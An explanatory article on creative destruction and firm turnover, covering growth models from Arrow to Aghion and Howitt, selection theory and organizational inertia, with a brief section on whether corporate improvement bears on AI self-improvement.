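# Creative destruction and firm turnover: improvement by replacing organizations or by organizations improving themselves

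## How an industry can improve when its firms do not

Productivity is how much a business, an industry or a whole economy produces from a given amount of work and equipment. Its long-term growth is the main reason one generation lives better than the last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), which awarded that year's economics prize for work on growth through innovation, described stagnation as the norm for most of human history until about two centuries ago.

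An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones. Replacement can raise productivity even if no firm improves between its founding and its closure. Economists use the term creative destruction, which Joseph Schumpeter made famous, for growth in which one firm wins business from another with a better product or method. They still disagree about how much growth comes from replacement and how much from firms improving themselves.

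### Firms and how to measure them

A firm is a business under single control, and an establishment is one of its places of work, such as a store, plant or office. The U.S. Census Bureau assigns to a firm every establishment under its operational control in its Business Dynamics Statistics, which cover most private American employers back to the 1970s. A bakery with one shop is one firm and one establishment, while a supermarket chain is one firm with perhaps a thousand establishments. An incumbent is a firm already selling in a market, an entrant is a firm new to it, and an exit is a firm's departure from it. Entry and exit together make up firm turnover. Creative destruction overlaps with turnover but can also happen without it, as when one incumbent takes another's customers and both stay open.

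Counting cases requires a rule for each of these terms. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a firm dies only when it and all its establishments cease operating, so a company absorbed in a merger does not count as an exit. The Bureau defines a startup as a firm of age zero, while the economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, whose work is summarized in the NBER's *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (2017), treat a firm as new until its fifth birthday. The choice between counting firms and counting establishments matters even more. When a chain closes a poor store and opens a good one across town, the establishment figures show a death and a birth, but the firm figures show a company that has improved itself.

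Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of price-adjusted output by an index of hours. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital. A bakery that installs a second oven and bakes more bread with the same staff has raised its labour productivity, but its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra capital would be expected to add. The Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that labour productivity in American private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points, changes in the make-up of the workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8 (the contributions do not sum to 2.2 because of rounding).

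### Ten firms

Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size, with productivities of 91, 92, 93 and so on up to 100, and no firm's productivity ever changes. The average is 95.5. Each year the least productive firm closes, and an entrant of the same size opens one point above the best. After one year the firms range from 92 to 101 and the average is 96.5. After ten years they range from 101 to 110, the average is 105.5, and none of the original ten survives. The industry's productivity has grown by about 1 percent a year, the pace of American TFP growth between 2019 and 2025, entirely because more productive firms replaced less productive ones.

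The average alone cannot distinguish this industry from one in which ten permanent firms each improve by a point a year. Economists call the part of an industry's growth that comes from surviving firms becoming more productive "within-firm growth". A third route is reallocation, in which workers, capital or sales move from some producers to others. If the firm at 91 stays open but half its workers move to the firm at 100, the average across all workers rises to 95.95, though no firm has entered, left or improved. Official industry figures are also weighted averages, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) notes in presenting its data on the spread of productivity between establishments.

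The example's weakness is that nothing so far explains how the entrant opens at 101. It replaces a firm at 91, a gain of ten points. Nine of those bring it level with the best incumbent, and only the tenth is new. To gain the nine, the entrant has to learn what existing firms already know. That knowledge can spread through an employee who leaves to start a business, a supplier who sells the same machine to everybody, or a rival who buys the product and takes it apart. If the entrant can learn less, the same rate of turnover gives very different results.

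| What happens each year | Average after 1 year | After 10 years | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst firm closes; entrant starts one point above the best | 96.5 | 105.5 | 1 point a year |
| Worst firm closes; entrant copies the best and adds nothing | 96.4 | 100 | None |
| Worst firm closes; entrant learns only the industry average and adds one point | 96.05 | 99.0 | About 0.18 points a year |
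| Worst firm closes; entrant learns nothing and starts at 91 | 95.5 | 95.5 | None |
| No firm opens or closes; each improves by one point | 96.5 | 105.5 | 1 point a year |

Once the industry consists entirely of such entrants and grows steadily by *g* points a year, its ten firms stand *g* points apart, so the newest is 4.5*g* above the average. The next entrant is *g* above the newest firm, or 5.5*g* above the average. By assumption, each entrant is one point above the average, so 5.5*g* = 1 and *g* is about 0.18. When entrants can learn only what the average firm knows, the industry grows less than a fifth as fast as it would if they could learn what the best firm knows.

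Copying without invention fails in another way. If entrants only match the best firm, the average rises quickly for a few years and then stays at 100, because every firm is now a copy of the old leader. Closing bad firms removes bad methods, but someone still has to invent better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that people design the complex features of real companies, and that selection by bankruptcy adds only a little.

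*Selection, Growth, and the Size Distribution of Firms* (Luttmer 2007) models growth as the result of firms' own improvements, the selection of successful firms, and imitation by entrants. Selection works fast in this model only if entry and imitation are easy. In Sampson's (2023) model of international trade, founders learn from the firms already operating. When competition drives out the weakest firms, average productivity rises at once, and later founders start from a higher level.

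It is hard to observe how easily knowledge passes between firms in practice, but the evidence suggests a good deal of friction. In the ten-firm example, a firm three quarters of the way up the productivity ranking is about 5 percent more productive than one a quarter of the way up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in the average American manufacturing industry in 2021, an establishment at the higher position produced about 2.6 times as much per hour as one at the lower position, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. The TFP gap is smaller, at about 1.7 times, but still far wider than in the example. Weighting establishments by hours worked leaves the labour productivity gap almost unchanged, so small plants do not explain it. Part of the gap probably reflects differences in products, since the beverages industry, for instance, includes makers of both ice and spirits. Even so, gaps of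 this size would be surprising if laggards and newcomers could simply copy the leaders.

The example also overstates the size of entrants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counted 284,000 establishment deaths in the first quarter of 2025 and 338,000 births in the last, among some 9.5 million private-sector establishments. That is 3 to 4 percent a quarter, so over a year turnover is at least as fast as in the ten-firm industry, though many of the births are new branches of old firms. But the new establishments had about three workers each, compared with roughly fourteen in the average establishment, and together they held less than 1 percent of private jobs. Entrants this small hardly change the industry average in their first year, however good they are. They matter if the best of them grow, but by then most studies class them as incumbents. Luttmer takes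 the small size of entrants as a sign that imitation must be difficult.

### Accompanying, causing and being necessary

Discussions of creative destruction often treat three claims as one: that turnover accompanies growth, that turnover causes growth, and that growth is impossible without turnover. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the next without contradiction.

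In the United States, hundreds of thousands of businesses open and close every quarter, and productivity rises in most years. This shows that turnover accompanies growth, but not that it causes growth. Turnover can be high without any growth, as in the example when every entrant starts at 91. When the two do rise together, something else may drive both. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues examine the hypothesis that a period of innovation first brings a surge of start-ups, then a phase of experimentation in which productivity differences between firms widen and productivity growth may even slow, and finally a shakeout with faster growth. If the hypothesis is right, innovation causes both the start-ups and the growth, and a government that subsidized start-ups in an industry with little innovation might increase turnover without raising productivity.

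The claim that turnover causes growth means that growth would be slower with less turnover, though other causes may still contribute more. In the NBER summary, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow estimate that creative destruction accounts for about a quarter of American growth, and that most of the rest comes from own innovation, a firm's improvement of products it already sells. On those figures, replacing one firm's products with another's is a real source of growth but far from the main one. Firm turnover alone could contribute even less, since established firms also take business from each other.

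The strongest claim about turnover, that growth needs it, is logically false, because ten permanent firms that each improve every year will grow for as long as they keep improving. John Hassler, who chaired the committee for the 2025 prize, came close to making the claim when he urged people to protect the mechanisms behind creative destruction "so that we do not fall back into stagnation". It could still be true in practice. Suppose each of the ten firms improves only because a rival would otherwise take its customers. No firm exits, so a statistician would credit all of the growth to the firms themselves, yet the growth depends on the possibility that a firm could be replaced. The measured share of growth from entry and exit therefore cannot settle whether growth needs turnover. The share can be low even when growth depends on the threat of replacement, and it can be high even if incumbents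 would have made the same improvements without the entrants.

### Why the question arises for AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a system able to improve its own design would do so repeatedly, with each round making the next easier, until it far surpassed human ability. Companies look like a natural test of that idea, because they combine many minds and computers and can reorganize themselves, hire better staff and pay for research into better tools. Benthall, in the blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, argued that many organizations are already more intelligent than humans and actively try to become more so. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), objected that the usual argument for catastrophe from AI, including the self-improvement cycle, applies about as well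 to corporations, and so proves too much unless someone can name the relevant difference. No company has improved explosively. One explanation is that improvement occurs mainly across the population of firms and only weakly within any one of them, in which case a single AI with no rivals might lack the main process of improvement. But there are competing explanations. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the label for companies only in a limited sense, and Robert Miles, in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, argues that on some tasks, probably including strategy, a large group does no better than its few cleverest members. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, also stresses that software, unlike a company, can be copied exactly.

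### What could settle it

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Growth theory can explain why newcomers would innovate where established firms hold back, but it cannot establish how often they do. Selection theory can show how much of a good firm's quality must reach later firms before the survival of better firms produces lasting improvement. Survival records measure whether leading firms lose their places and whether they now lose them faster, which is evidence about turnover and only indirectly about growth. Productivity accounting divides an industry's growth into within-firm growth, reallocation and net entry, which is the combined contribution of producers that open and producers that close. It cannot show what the survivors would have done without the threat of replacement. Model-based estimates try to separate own innovation from creative destruction when neither can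 be observed directly, and they are only as good as the assumptions that link innovation to the data.

Shocks are the most useful cases for studying causation. When a new policy or technology makes replacement easier in one place but not in a similar one, the difference in their later growth is some measure of the effect of replacement, provided the shock did not also change growth in another way. Experiments with AI systems allow a more direct comparison. A researcher can give the same budget to a population of competing variants and to a single system that revises itself, and see whether the single system stalls.

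## Growth theory: why newcomers might innovate when established firms do not

In the ten-firm example, entrants bring every new idea and the incumbents never improve. Economists have found a reason why a real incumbent might also leave a profitable idea to someone else, despite advantages that ought to make it the better innovator. It knows the trade, has customers and cash, and can hire the people who might otherwise leave to found a rival. The reason concerns what the incumbent would gain from the idea, and it applies even to a firm that is as good at research as any newcomer.

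### Schumpeter's two innovators

Schumpeter gave two accounts of who innovates, about thirty years apart. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (Schumpeter 1911) he defined development as carrying out "new combinations", by which he meant new products, methods, markets, sources of supply and ways of organizing an industry. He wrote that these usually come from new firms that start up alongside the old ones: "in general it is not the owner of stage-coaches who builds railways". The founder of a new firm usually has no earlier business to pay for the venture, so he borrows from a bank and outbids established producers for workers and materials. The old firms therefore lose resources as well as customers. Schumpeter allowed that the owners of an old business sometimes introduce the new one themselves.

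*Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (Schumpeter 1942) concludes that the large enterprise had become the most powerful engine of economic progress, a conclusion Lazonick quotes in *The Theory of Innovative Enterprise*. Schumpeter traced the greatest improvements in the goods workers bought to "the doors of the large concerns". He also credited big manufacturers with much of the progress in small-scale industries such as farming, which bought machinery from them. He observed that a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it can afford one. Part of his evidence was that output had grown no more slowly since the 1890s, when the largest firms became common, than before. That counts against the idea that big business severely slowed growth, but growth might have had other causes and might have been faster without the largest firms.

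The two accounts are closer than they look. In the 1934 English edition of the earlier book, Schumpeter already predicted that as "great combines" took over from small competitors, innovation would increasingly take place within a single organization. In the 1942 pages reprinted as *Creative Destruction*, he wrote that large firms are never safe, because the competition that counts comes from new products, new technologies and new types of organization, and strikes at the "very lives" of existing firms. A large firm might therefore do all of its industry's innovating, but only because someone else could otherwise destroy it.

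### What an incumbent has to lose

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow 1962) compares what an innovation is worth to a monopolist and to a new firm. Suppose a monopolist expects to earn 80 from its present product, and a better product would earn 100. The monopolist would gain only 20 by introducing the better product, because it would give up the 80 it already expected. A new firm with the same product would gain the full 100, provided the product made the old one unsaleable. If the research costs 50, the new firm would come out 50 ahead and the monopolist 30 behind, so only the new firm would invest. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, a name that Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits to Jean Tirole.

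Arrow himself analyzed inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce, and he showed that the monopolist gains less even when the old method remains usable. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80, selling 20 units and earning 400. In a competitive industry, the price equals the cost of 60, and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor can license a cheaper method to every firm in the competitive industry, but cannot charge a royalty greater than the saving, because the firms would go back to the old method.

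| | Cost falls from 60 to 50 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit before the invention | 400 | 400 |
| Monopolist's profit after it | 625 | 2,025 |
| Monopolist's gain | 225 | 1,625 |
| Outside inventor's royalties from a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
| Royalties divided by monopolist's gain | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The monopolist gains less in both columns, but its disadvantage is proportionally smaller for the bigger invention. Arrow proved that this holds generally, because the difference between the two rewards can never exceed the monopolist's old profit and so matters less as the invention becomes more valuable. The replacement effect is therefore a poor explanation of why established firms miss revolutionary inventions. A stage-coach line's profits were small beside those of a successful railway, so a coach owner able to build the railway would have lost little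 by giving them up. If incumbents do tend to miss such inventions, as Clayton Christensen argued from the history of disk drives, the main cause must be something else.

Arrow also used "monopoly" strictly, to mean a market closed to entrants, in which only the monopolist can invent. He regarded a firm with a temporary lead as closer to a competitive one. He was comparing two separate markets, and in the closed one nothing replaces the monopolist. If the research costs 50, customers there go without the better product, and if it costs 15, the monopolist does the research and keeps the extra 5.

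The result holds less reliably for new products than for cheaper production methods. A monopolist can often sell the old product alongside the new one, as a telephone maker does when it keeps selling last year's model to customers who will not pay for the latest. Gilbert describes models in which this makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a newcomer with nothing else to sell. A competitive firm also has some profit to lose if customers prefer its version of the old product.

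Patents also matter, because size becomes an advantage when an inventor can neither license a method nor keep it exclusive. Arrow ignored the difficulty of stopping others from using an invention. A method that saves one dollar a unit is worth a million dollars a year to a firm that makes a million units, but only a thousand to a firm that makes a thousand. This is the best theoretical argument for Schumpeter's later view. Gilbert found modest support for it in the empirical studies where firms improve their own production methods, but little evidence that monopoly encourages new products.

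### Innovating to keep a rival out

Most incumbents face the possibility that someone else will innovate if they do not. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that this threat can make a patent worth more to an incumbent than to an entrant. Suppose the incumbent will earn 100 if it patents the new product first. If an entrant gets the patent, the incumbent can still sell the old product, but the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 40 and the entrant 30. The patent is then worth 60 to the incumbent (100 minus 40) but only 30 to the entrant, which would otherwise earn nothing. If the patent goes to whoever spends most on research, the incumbent can outspend the entrant and still profit.

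This calculation leaves out the incumbent's present profit of 80 because the incumbent will lose it whoever wins. The incumbent has an advantage because a monopolist earns more than two competitors combined, here 100 against 70. Under competition, the other 30 would go to customers through lower prices, and the incumbent will pay to prevent that. The advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one worthless. The winner of the race then earns 100 and the loser earns nothing, so each firm would pay up to 100 for the patent.

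Gilbert lists several conditions that the argument needs. The highest spender must be almost certain to win, the patent must be the only way into the market, the incumbent must have no competitors in the old product, and the entrant must be unable to sell the patent to the incumbent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, examined what happens if the entrant can sell. An entrant with the patent can earn 30 by competing, but the incumbent would pay up to 60 to avoid the competition. If they settle on 45, winning the patent is worth 45 to the entrant and losing it costs the incumbent 45, so the incumbent has no reason to outspend the entrant on research. The monopoly survives, but the invention may well come from outside, as it does when a large company buys a start-up.

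Pre-emption can also protect a firm without improving what it sells, so the threat of entry can lead to an invention without leading to growth. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) point out that in Gilbert and Newbery's analysis an incumbent may profit from patenting a new technology that it neither uses nor licenses, as long as the patent costs less than the profits it protects.

### When nobody can be sure of winning

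Research is rarely as certain as an auction, where the highest bidder always wins. In a 1983 article, Jennifer Reinganum assumed that spending more on research raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment but never guarantees it. Under this assumption, an incumbent has less reason to hurry than a challenger with no existing profits, because the incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds, and succeeding early would end them sooner.

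A calculation much cruder than her model shows how this combines Arrow's argument with the reply. Let *q* be the chance that the entrant will innovate if the incumbent does not. With probability 1 − *q*, the entrant would have stayed out anyway, and innovating raises the incumbent's profit from 80 to 100, a gain of 20. With probability *q*, the incumbent earns 100 by innovating instead of falling to 40, a gain of 60. Its expected gain is therefore 20 + 40*q*. The entrant's gain is 30, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive if *q* is above one quarter. If the new product would make the old one worthless, the incumbent's expected gain is 20 + 80*q* and the entrant's gain is 100, so the incumbent has the weaker incentive unless entry is certain.

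An incumbent's willingness to innovate depends on whether it believes a challenger is a threat. Reinganum found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger when the innovation makes the old product worthless, and in some cases when it does not. When the new product is a close substitute for the old one, the incumbent can invest more than the challenger, and Gilbert easily constructed examples in which it invests more than twice as much.

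*Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum) extends the analysis to a series of innovations, each better than the last. Each winner holds a monopoly for a while, then loses it to one of the challengers, each of whom invests more than the incumbent. The model derives creative destruction solely from firms' profit calculations. This result assumes that past research confers no advantage, so a firm with twenty years of experience has the same chance of innovating per dollar spent as one that started yesterday.

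Other economists have dropped that assumption and reached different conclusions. If experience counts and the outcome of research is predictable, a leader that is far enough ahead cannot lose, and its rivals give up. Gilbert compares such a leader to the leading boat in a sailing race, which only has to keep blocking the others' wind. But in Ulrich Doraszelski's simulations of races where luck also matters, the leader sometimes relies on its accumulated knowledge while the follower spends more and catches up. Nobody can tell from theory alone whether leaders will stay ahead. It depends on how much of a firm's research remains useful for its next discovery, which surely varies between industries such as aircraft engines and mobile games.

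### An economy that grows by replacement

All of this concerns single industries. In an article of 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built the same incentives into a model of a whole economy, and this work earned them half of the 2025 economics prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction". Joel Mokyr, a historian of technology, received the other half. The model gave rise to a large family of others, which Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013) survey in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*

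In the basic version of the model, the economy makes its consumer goods with a single kind of input, which can be pictured as a machine. The firm that owns the patent on the best machine has a monopoly. Skilled workers either make machines or do research, and every hour of research has the same small chance of producing a better design, whoever does it. When a researcher succeeds, the new machine raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and the researcher takes all the old monopolist's customers and becomes the new monopolist. The others then start work on the next design. The patent prevents them from selling the current machine but not from studying it, so each new design builds on the best one so far.

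The economy's average growth rate is then the arrival rate of innovations multiplied by the natural logarithm of the step size:

*g* = *a* × ln *s*

Here *a* is the average number of innovations a year and *s* is the factor by which each one multiplies productivity. If an innovation arrives every four years on average, *a* is 0.25. If each raises productivity by 8 percent, *s* is 1.08 and its logarithm is about 0.077. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.077, or about 1.9 percent a year. The formula uses the logarithm because the gains compound, so four years of growth at 1.9 percent come to about 8 percent. Productivity in the model stays flat for years at a time and then jumps, and the formula gives the long-run average growth rate.

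The arrival rate of innovations depends on how many people do research, and that depends on what a successful innovator can expect to earn. A monopoly that earns one unit of profit a year would be worth 20 units if it lasted forever and the interest rate were 5 percent. If the monopolist also faces a 25 percent risk of replacement each year, the monopoly's value is the annual profit divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.05 + 0.25, or about 3.3 units. If innovations came twice as often, the value would fall to 1.8. Outsiders do research because they can replace the monopolist, but they do less of it because they expect to be replaced in turn. People move into research until an hour of it pays, on average, no more than an hour spent making machines.

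When outsiders just break even on research, the incumbent does none. If its position is worth 1 today, the next monopolist's will be worth 1.08, because profits rise in step with productivity. An outsider who makes the next discovery gains 1.08. The incumbent would lose its existing position, worth 1, so its net gain would be only 0.08, or about 7 percent of the outsider's. It would lose heavily on an hour of research on which an outsider breaks even. To make research worthwhile, it would have to be more than 13 times as productive at it as outsiders are.

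In Aghion and Howitt's model, an hour of research by the incumbent would have the same chance of success as an hour by any challenger. The incumbent does no research because of Arrow's replacement effect and outsiders' freedom to enter. The model is therefore not evidence that old firms lose the ability to innovate, which is a separate claim about organizations.

Growth need not stop even if nobody could replace the incumbent. Suppose the law made its monopoly permanent, and take its current profit as one unit a year. An 8 percent improvement would then bring it an extra 0.08 units every year forever, worth 1.6 units at 5 percent interest. An outsider who made the same improvement in the original economy would gain 1.08 units a year for as long as its monopoly lasted, worth 3.6 units. The protected monopolist would therefore turn down some research that an outsider would undertake, but it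 would still pay for any discovery that cost it less than 1.6 units. Growth would probably be slower, by an amount that depends on the cost of research.

More innovation is not always better for society in this model. The outsider's 3.6 units include profits that it takes from the old firm, and competition for those profits can draw too many people into research. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, note that this "business stealing" raises the private reward for research relative to its benefit to society. The knowledge that later innovators get for free has the opposite effect, because no innovator is paid for it. The Academy also noted that established companies have a motive to block innovations they expect to lose from, a conflict that the basic model omits.

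### Established firms as innovators

Many established companies spend heavily on research, contrary to the prediction that incumbents do none. Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum removed this prediction in 2004 by letting a firm own many products. In their model, a firm innovates by improving a product that another firm owns and taking it over. Because the economy contains a vast number of products, a firm's research almost never improves one of its own, so the replacement effect disappears. An established firm therefore has the same motive as a start-up to innovate in other firms' markets.

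A firm in this model gains one product when it makes a discovery, loses one when another firm takes it, and closes when it has none left. A firm with ten products has ten times the know-how of a firm with one, and it makes discoveries ten times as often at ten times the total cost. This helps to explain why small firms close more often than large ones, since a firm with one product closes if it loses that product. It also accounts for the very wide range of firm sizes in real economies, because firms that start alike can grow to different sizes by luck. Garcia-Macia and colleagues suggest that in retailing a new store is equivalent to a new product, as when Walmart opens a branch and draws customers from existing local shops.

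The growth formula stays the same, but *a* now includes every takeover of a product, whether by an entrant or an established firm. Suppose another firm improves and takes over each product once every four years on average, and established firms make four of every five takeovers. Growth is still 1.9 percent, but entrants supply only a fifth of it. Firm closures add nothing to growth by themselves, because a firm closes only as a result of losing its last product.

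Entry may still matter in the long run. If established firms made all the takeovers, the number of firms would keep falling, because no new firms would replace those that closed. With one takeover per product every four years, only about one in eleven firms that began with a single product would survive for forty years. The survivors would own a growing share of the economy. Eventually so few might be left that each firm's research would often improve products it already owned, and the replacement effect would return.

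In Klette and Kortum's model, firms never improve the products they already sell, though most companies' engineers work mainly on such improvements. Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr added this kind of innovation in a model published in 2018. In their model, established firms do research both to improve their own products and to capture products from rivals, while entrants can only do the latter. The replacement effect still reduces the reward for improving one's own products, but it no longer reduces the amount of this research to zero, because the cost of research rises with the amount a firm does.

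In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, every hour of research is equally productive, so a firm with a smaller reward than an outsider does none. If some improvements are cheap, the same firm still does some research, though less than an outsider would. Using Arrow's numbers, suppose each of four improvements would raise the incumbent's profit by 20 and earn an outsider 100, and the research costs are 5, 15, 40 and 60. The incumbent would pay for only the first two, while the outsider would pay for all four.

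If each product is improved by 8 percent once every eight years by its owner and once every eight years by a rival, it improves every four years on average, and growth is again 1.9 percent. Growth would be the same if owners made all these improvements. Garcia-Macia and colleagues base their estimates for the American economy on a similar additive equation, with a further term for entirely new products. But they take the frequency of each kind of innovation as given. Their equation can therefore measure how much owners improve their products, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that owners would improve them less if rivals stopped competing.

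### How much competition is best

In 2005 Aghion and Howitt, with Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell and Rachel Griffith, built a model around that possibility. Each industry in it has two firms, with no entry or exit, and the two are either level in technology or one step apart. The leader can never get more than one step ahead, because whenever it advances, the follower can copy its previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none until its rival draws level.

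Suppose a leader earns 100 and a follower earns nothing. If competition is weak, two firms that are level avoid undercutting each other and earn 40 each, so a firm gains 60 by pulling ahead and 40 by catching up. If competition is fierce, level firms earn only 10 each. They try much harder to pull ahead because they would now gain 90, while followers hardly try to catch up because they would gain only 10.

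The overall effect depends on how many industries are level. When competition is weak, level firms earn fairly good profits without innovating, so they innovate slowly and many industries stay level for a long time. More competition mainly affects these firms and raises innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, and most industries consist of a leader that does not innovate and a follower with little incentive to do so. More competition then weakens the follower's incentive further and lowers innovation. Within a suitable range of research costs and copying speeds, innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. The five economists found this pattern in the patents of British firms.

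In this model, fear of a rival drives most of the innovation, even though no firm ever closes. The model also shows that a stronger threat does not always produce more effort, because a firm has little reason to try if it expects competition to take most of its profit even when it succeeds.

### What makes replacement necessary

Aghion and Howitt proved that replacement can sustain growth indefinitely. Each new firm makes only one improvement, but it starts from the best existing product, so the improvements accumulate. Other theories have growth without replacement. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, growth comes from new products that are sold alongside the old ones. Garcia-Macia and colleagues also cite a 1998 model by Per Krusell in which firms improve their own products.

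In growth theory, replacement is necessary only if economists assume that incumbents will not or cannot improve themselves. In the basic 1992 model, the incumbent does no research because new products make old ones worthless, every hour of research is equally productive, and outsiders can enter freely with the best existing knowledge. The last assumption seems the least realistic, because productivity varies widely between establishments in the same industry. Growth depends more on established firms improving themselves when it is harder for newcomers to learn what the leaders know.

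## Selection theory: whether firms evolve by survival of the better ones

In selection theory, firms differ, some of them close, and those that remain may be better on average than the original group, even if nobody in the industry knows why. This assumes much less than growth theory, in which people in firms work out what an innovation would earn them. Biologists explain eyes and wings by a similar process, and economists have argued since the 1950s about how far it applies to companies. One difficulty is that species evolve because offspring resemble their parents, and it is much less clear what a new firm inherits, or from whom.

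### Survival without understanding

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that managers cannot maximize profits when they do not know what will happen. Every decision has a range of possible results, and because the ranges overlap, nobody can tell beforehand which decision will earn the most. But to survive, a firm only has to make some profit, which it can do by being better than its actual competitors, whatever its managers were thinking.

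Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says truthfully that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The industry ends up with less labour per machine, although no firm has changed its methods.

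Alchian's article only partly defends the assumption that firms maximize profits, although *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that mainstream economists value it as a powerful defence. Selection can favour only methods that some firm has tried, and Alchian compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

Survival can also result from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if heirs took over from the players, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. Surviving for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence that a company is well run, unless one knows how many similar companies started out.

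### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952 that firms, unlike organisms, have motives and make choices. Levallois traces her argument and its background in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*. Penrose held that a theory of the firm has to include the deliberate pursuit of profit, and that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained. She also thought biological language made the growth of big business look natural and inevitable. Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who had compared that growth to producing a perfect rose by sacrificing the early buds around it.

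Alchian left managers' purposes out only at first, to see how much selection could do alone, and then brought them back as imitation and trial and error. He and Penrose differed more over how much a firm can learn from its own experience. Alchian pointed out that trial and error works only if a manager can compare the results of different actions. A bakery can sell two recipes in the same week and keep the better one, but a company that moves its whole business into a new market cannot see what would have happened otherwise. The more a firm's decisions resemble the bakery's, the more it can improve itself and the less improvement depends on which firms survive. Penrose later grew friendlier to evolutionary economics.

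### Why reliable firms may be slow to change

A firm may choose to change but be unable to. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed explaining organizations by competition and selection between them, because internal pressures make an organization's structure hard to alter. In a 1984 article, they explained where those pressures come from.

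Hannan and Freeman argued that customers, investors and employees favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions, sometimes even at the expense of efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle service and in June 1961 provided an extra aircraft for one person. To be this reliable, an organization needs standard procedures and settled roles that stay the same from day to day. But staff come to depend on these arrangements and defend them. Selection for reliability therefore also favours organizations that are slow to change. Hannan and Freeman called this slowness structural inertia. They defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than conditions around it change.

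The theory applies to four "core" features: an organization's mission, its form of authority, its basic technology and its general approach to customers. A university often changes its textbooks, but would find it extremely hard to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. Hannan and Freeman predicted that trying to change a core feature raises an organization's risk of death, because it disrupts the reliability that kept the organization alive. A firm can therefore die during the transition even if the new structure would have suited it better.

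*Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) describes how one change in an organization leads to others. In 1920, for example, General Motors was a loose collection of divisions and adopted a structure midway between central command and full divisional independence. It then had to revise its product policy, coordination methods and financial policy to fit. An organization misses opportunities while it makes such adjustments, and they take longer if its parts are tightly connected or slow to respond. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) proves in a formal model that selection raises the median level of inertia in a closed population over time. If the theorem applies to real industries, selection gradually removes the firms most inclined to remake themselves. But the theorem assumes that deep change is dangerous, which is an empirical question.

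Researchers have tested that assumption on many kinds of organization. Kelly and Amburgey followed American airlines from 1962 to 1985, a period that includes deregulation. They also report two earlier studies, one of voluntary organizations and one of Californian savings and loan associations. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (*Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, 2006) studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders what model they had in mind for choosing, managing and keeping employees, then looked at what happened to companies that later abandoned it.

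| Organizations | Change | Risk of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary organizations | Area served; sponsor | Higher |
| Voluntary organizations | Goals; structure | No clear difference |
| Voluntary organizations | Chief executive | Lower |
| Californian savings and loans | Three core changes | Higher |
| Californian savings and loans | Five other core changes | No clear difference |
| American airlines | Broader or narrower range of business | No clear difference |
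| Silicon Valley companies | Founder's employment model | Higher |
| Silicon Valley companies | Outsider replaces founder as chief executive | Little difference |

The results support a weaker claim than the original one, namely that some deep changes are dangerous and others are not. Hannan and colleagues list about a dozen earlier tests and say that most, but not all, of the researchers read their results as support. Some of that agreement may arise because the theory is flexible. In the 2003 article, Hannan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had counted a very wide variety of features as core, and that the original restriction to four "now seems unfounded". Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a company in trouble has more reason to attempt a drastic change and is more likely to fail whatever it does. The evidence on age is worse for the theory, which predicts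 that older organizations change their core features less often. Studies of voluntary organizations and day care centres in Toronto found that older ones changed them more often.

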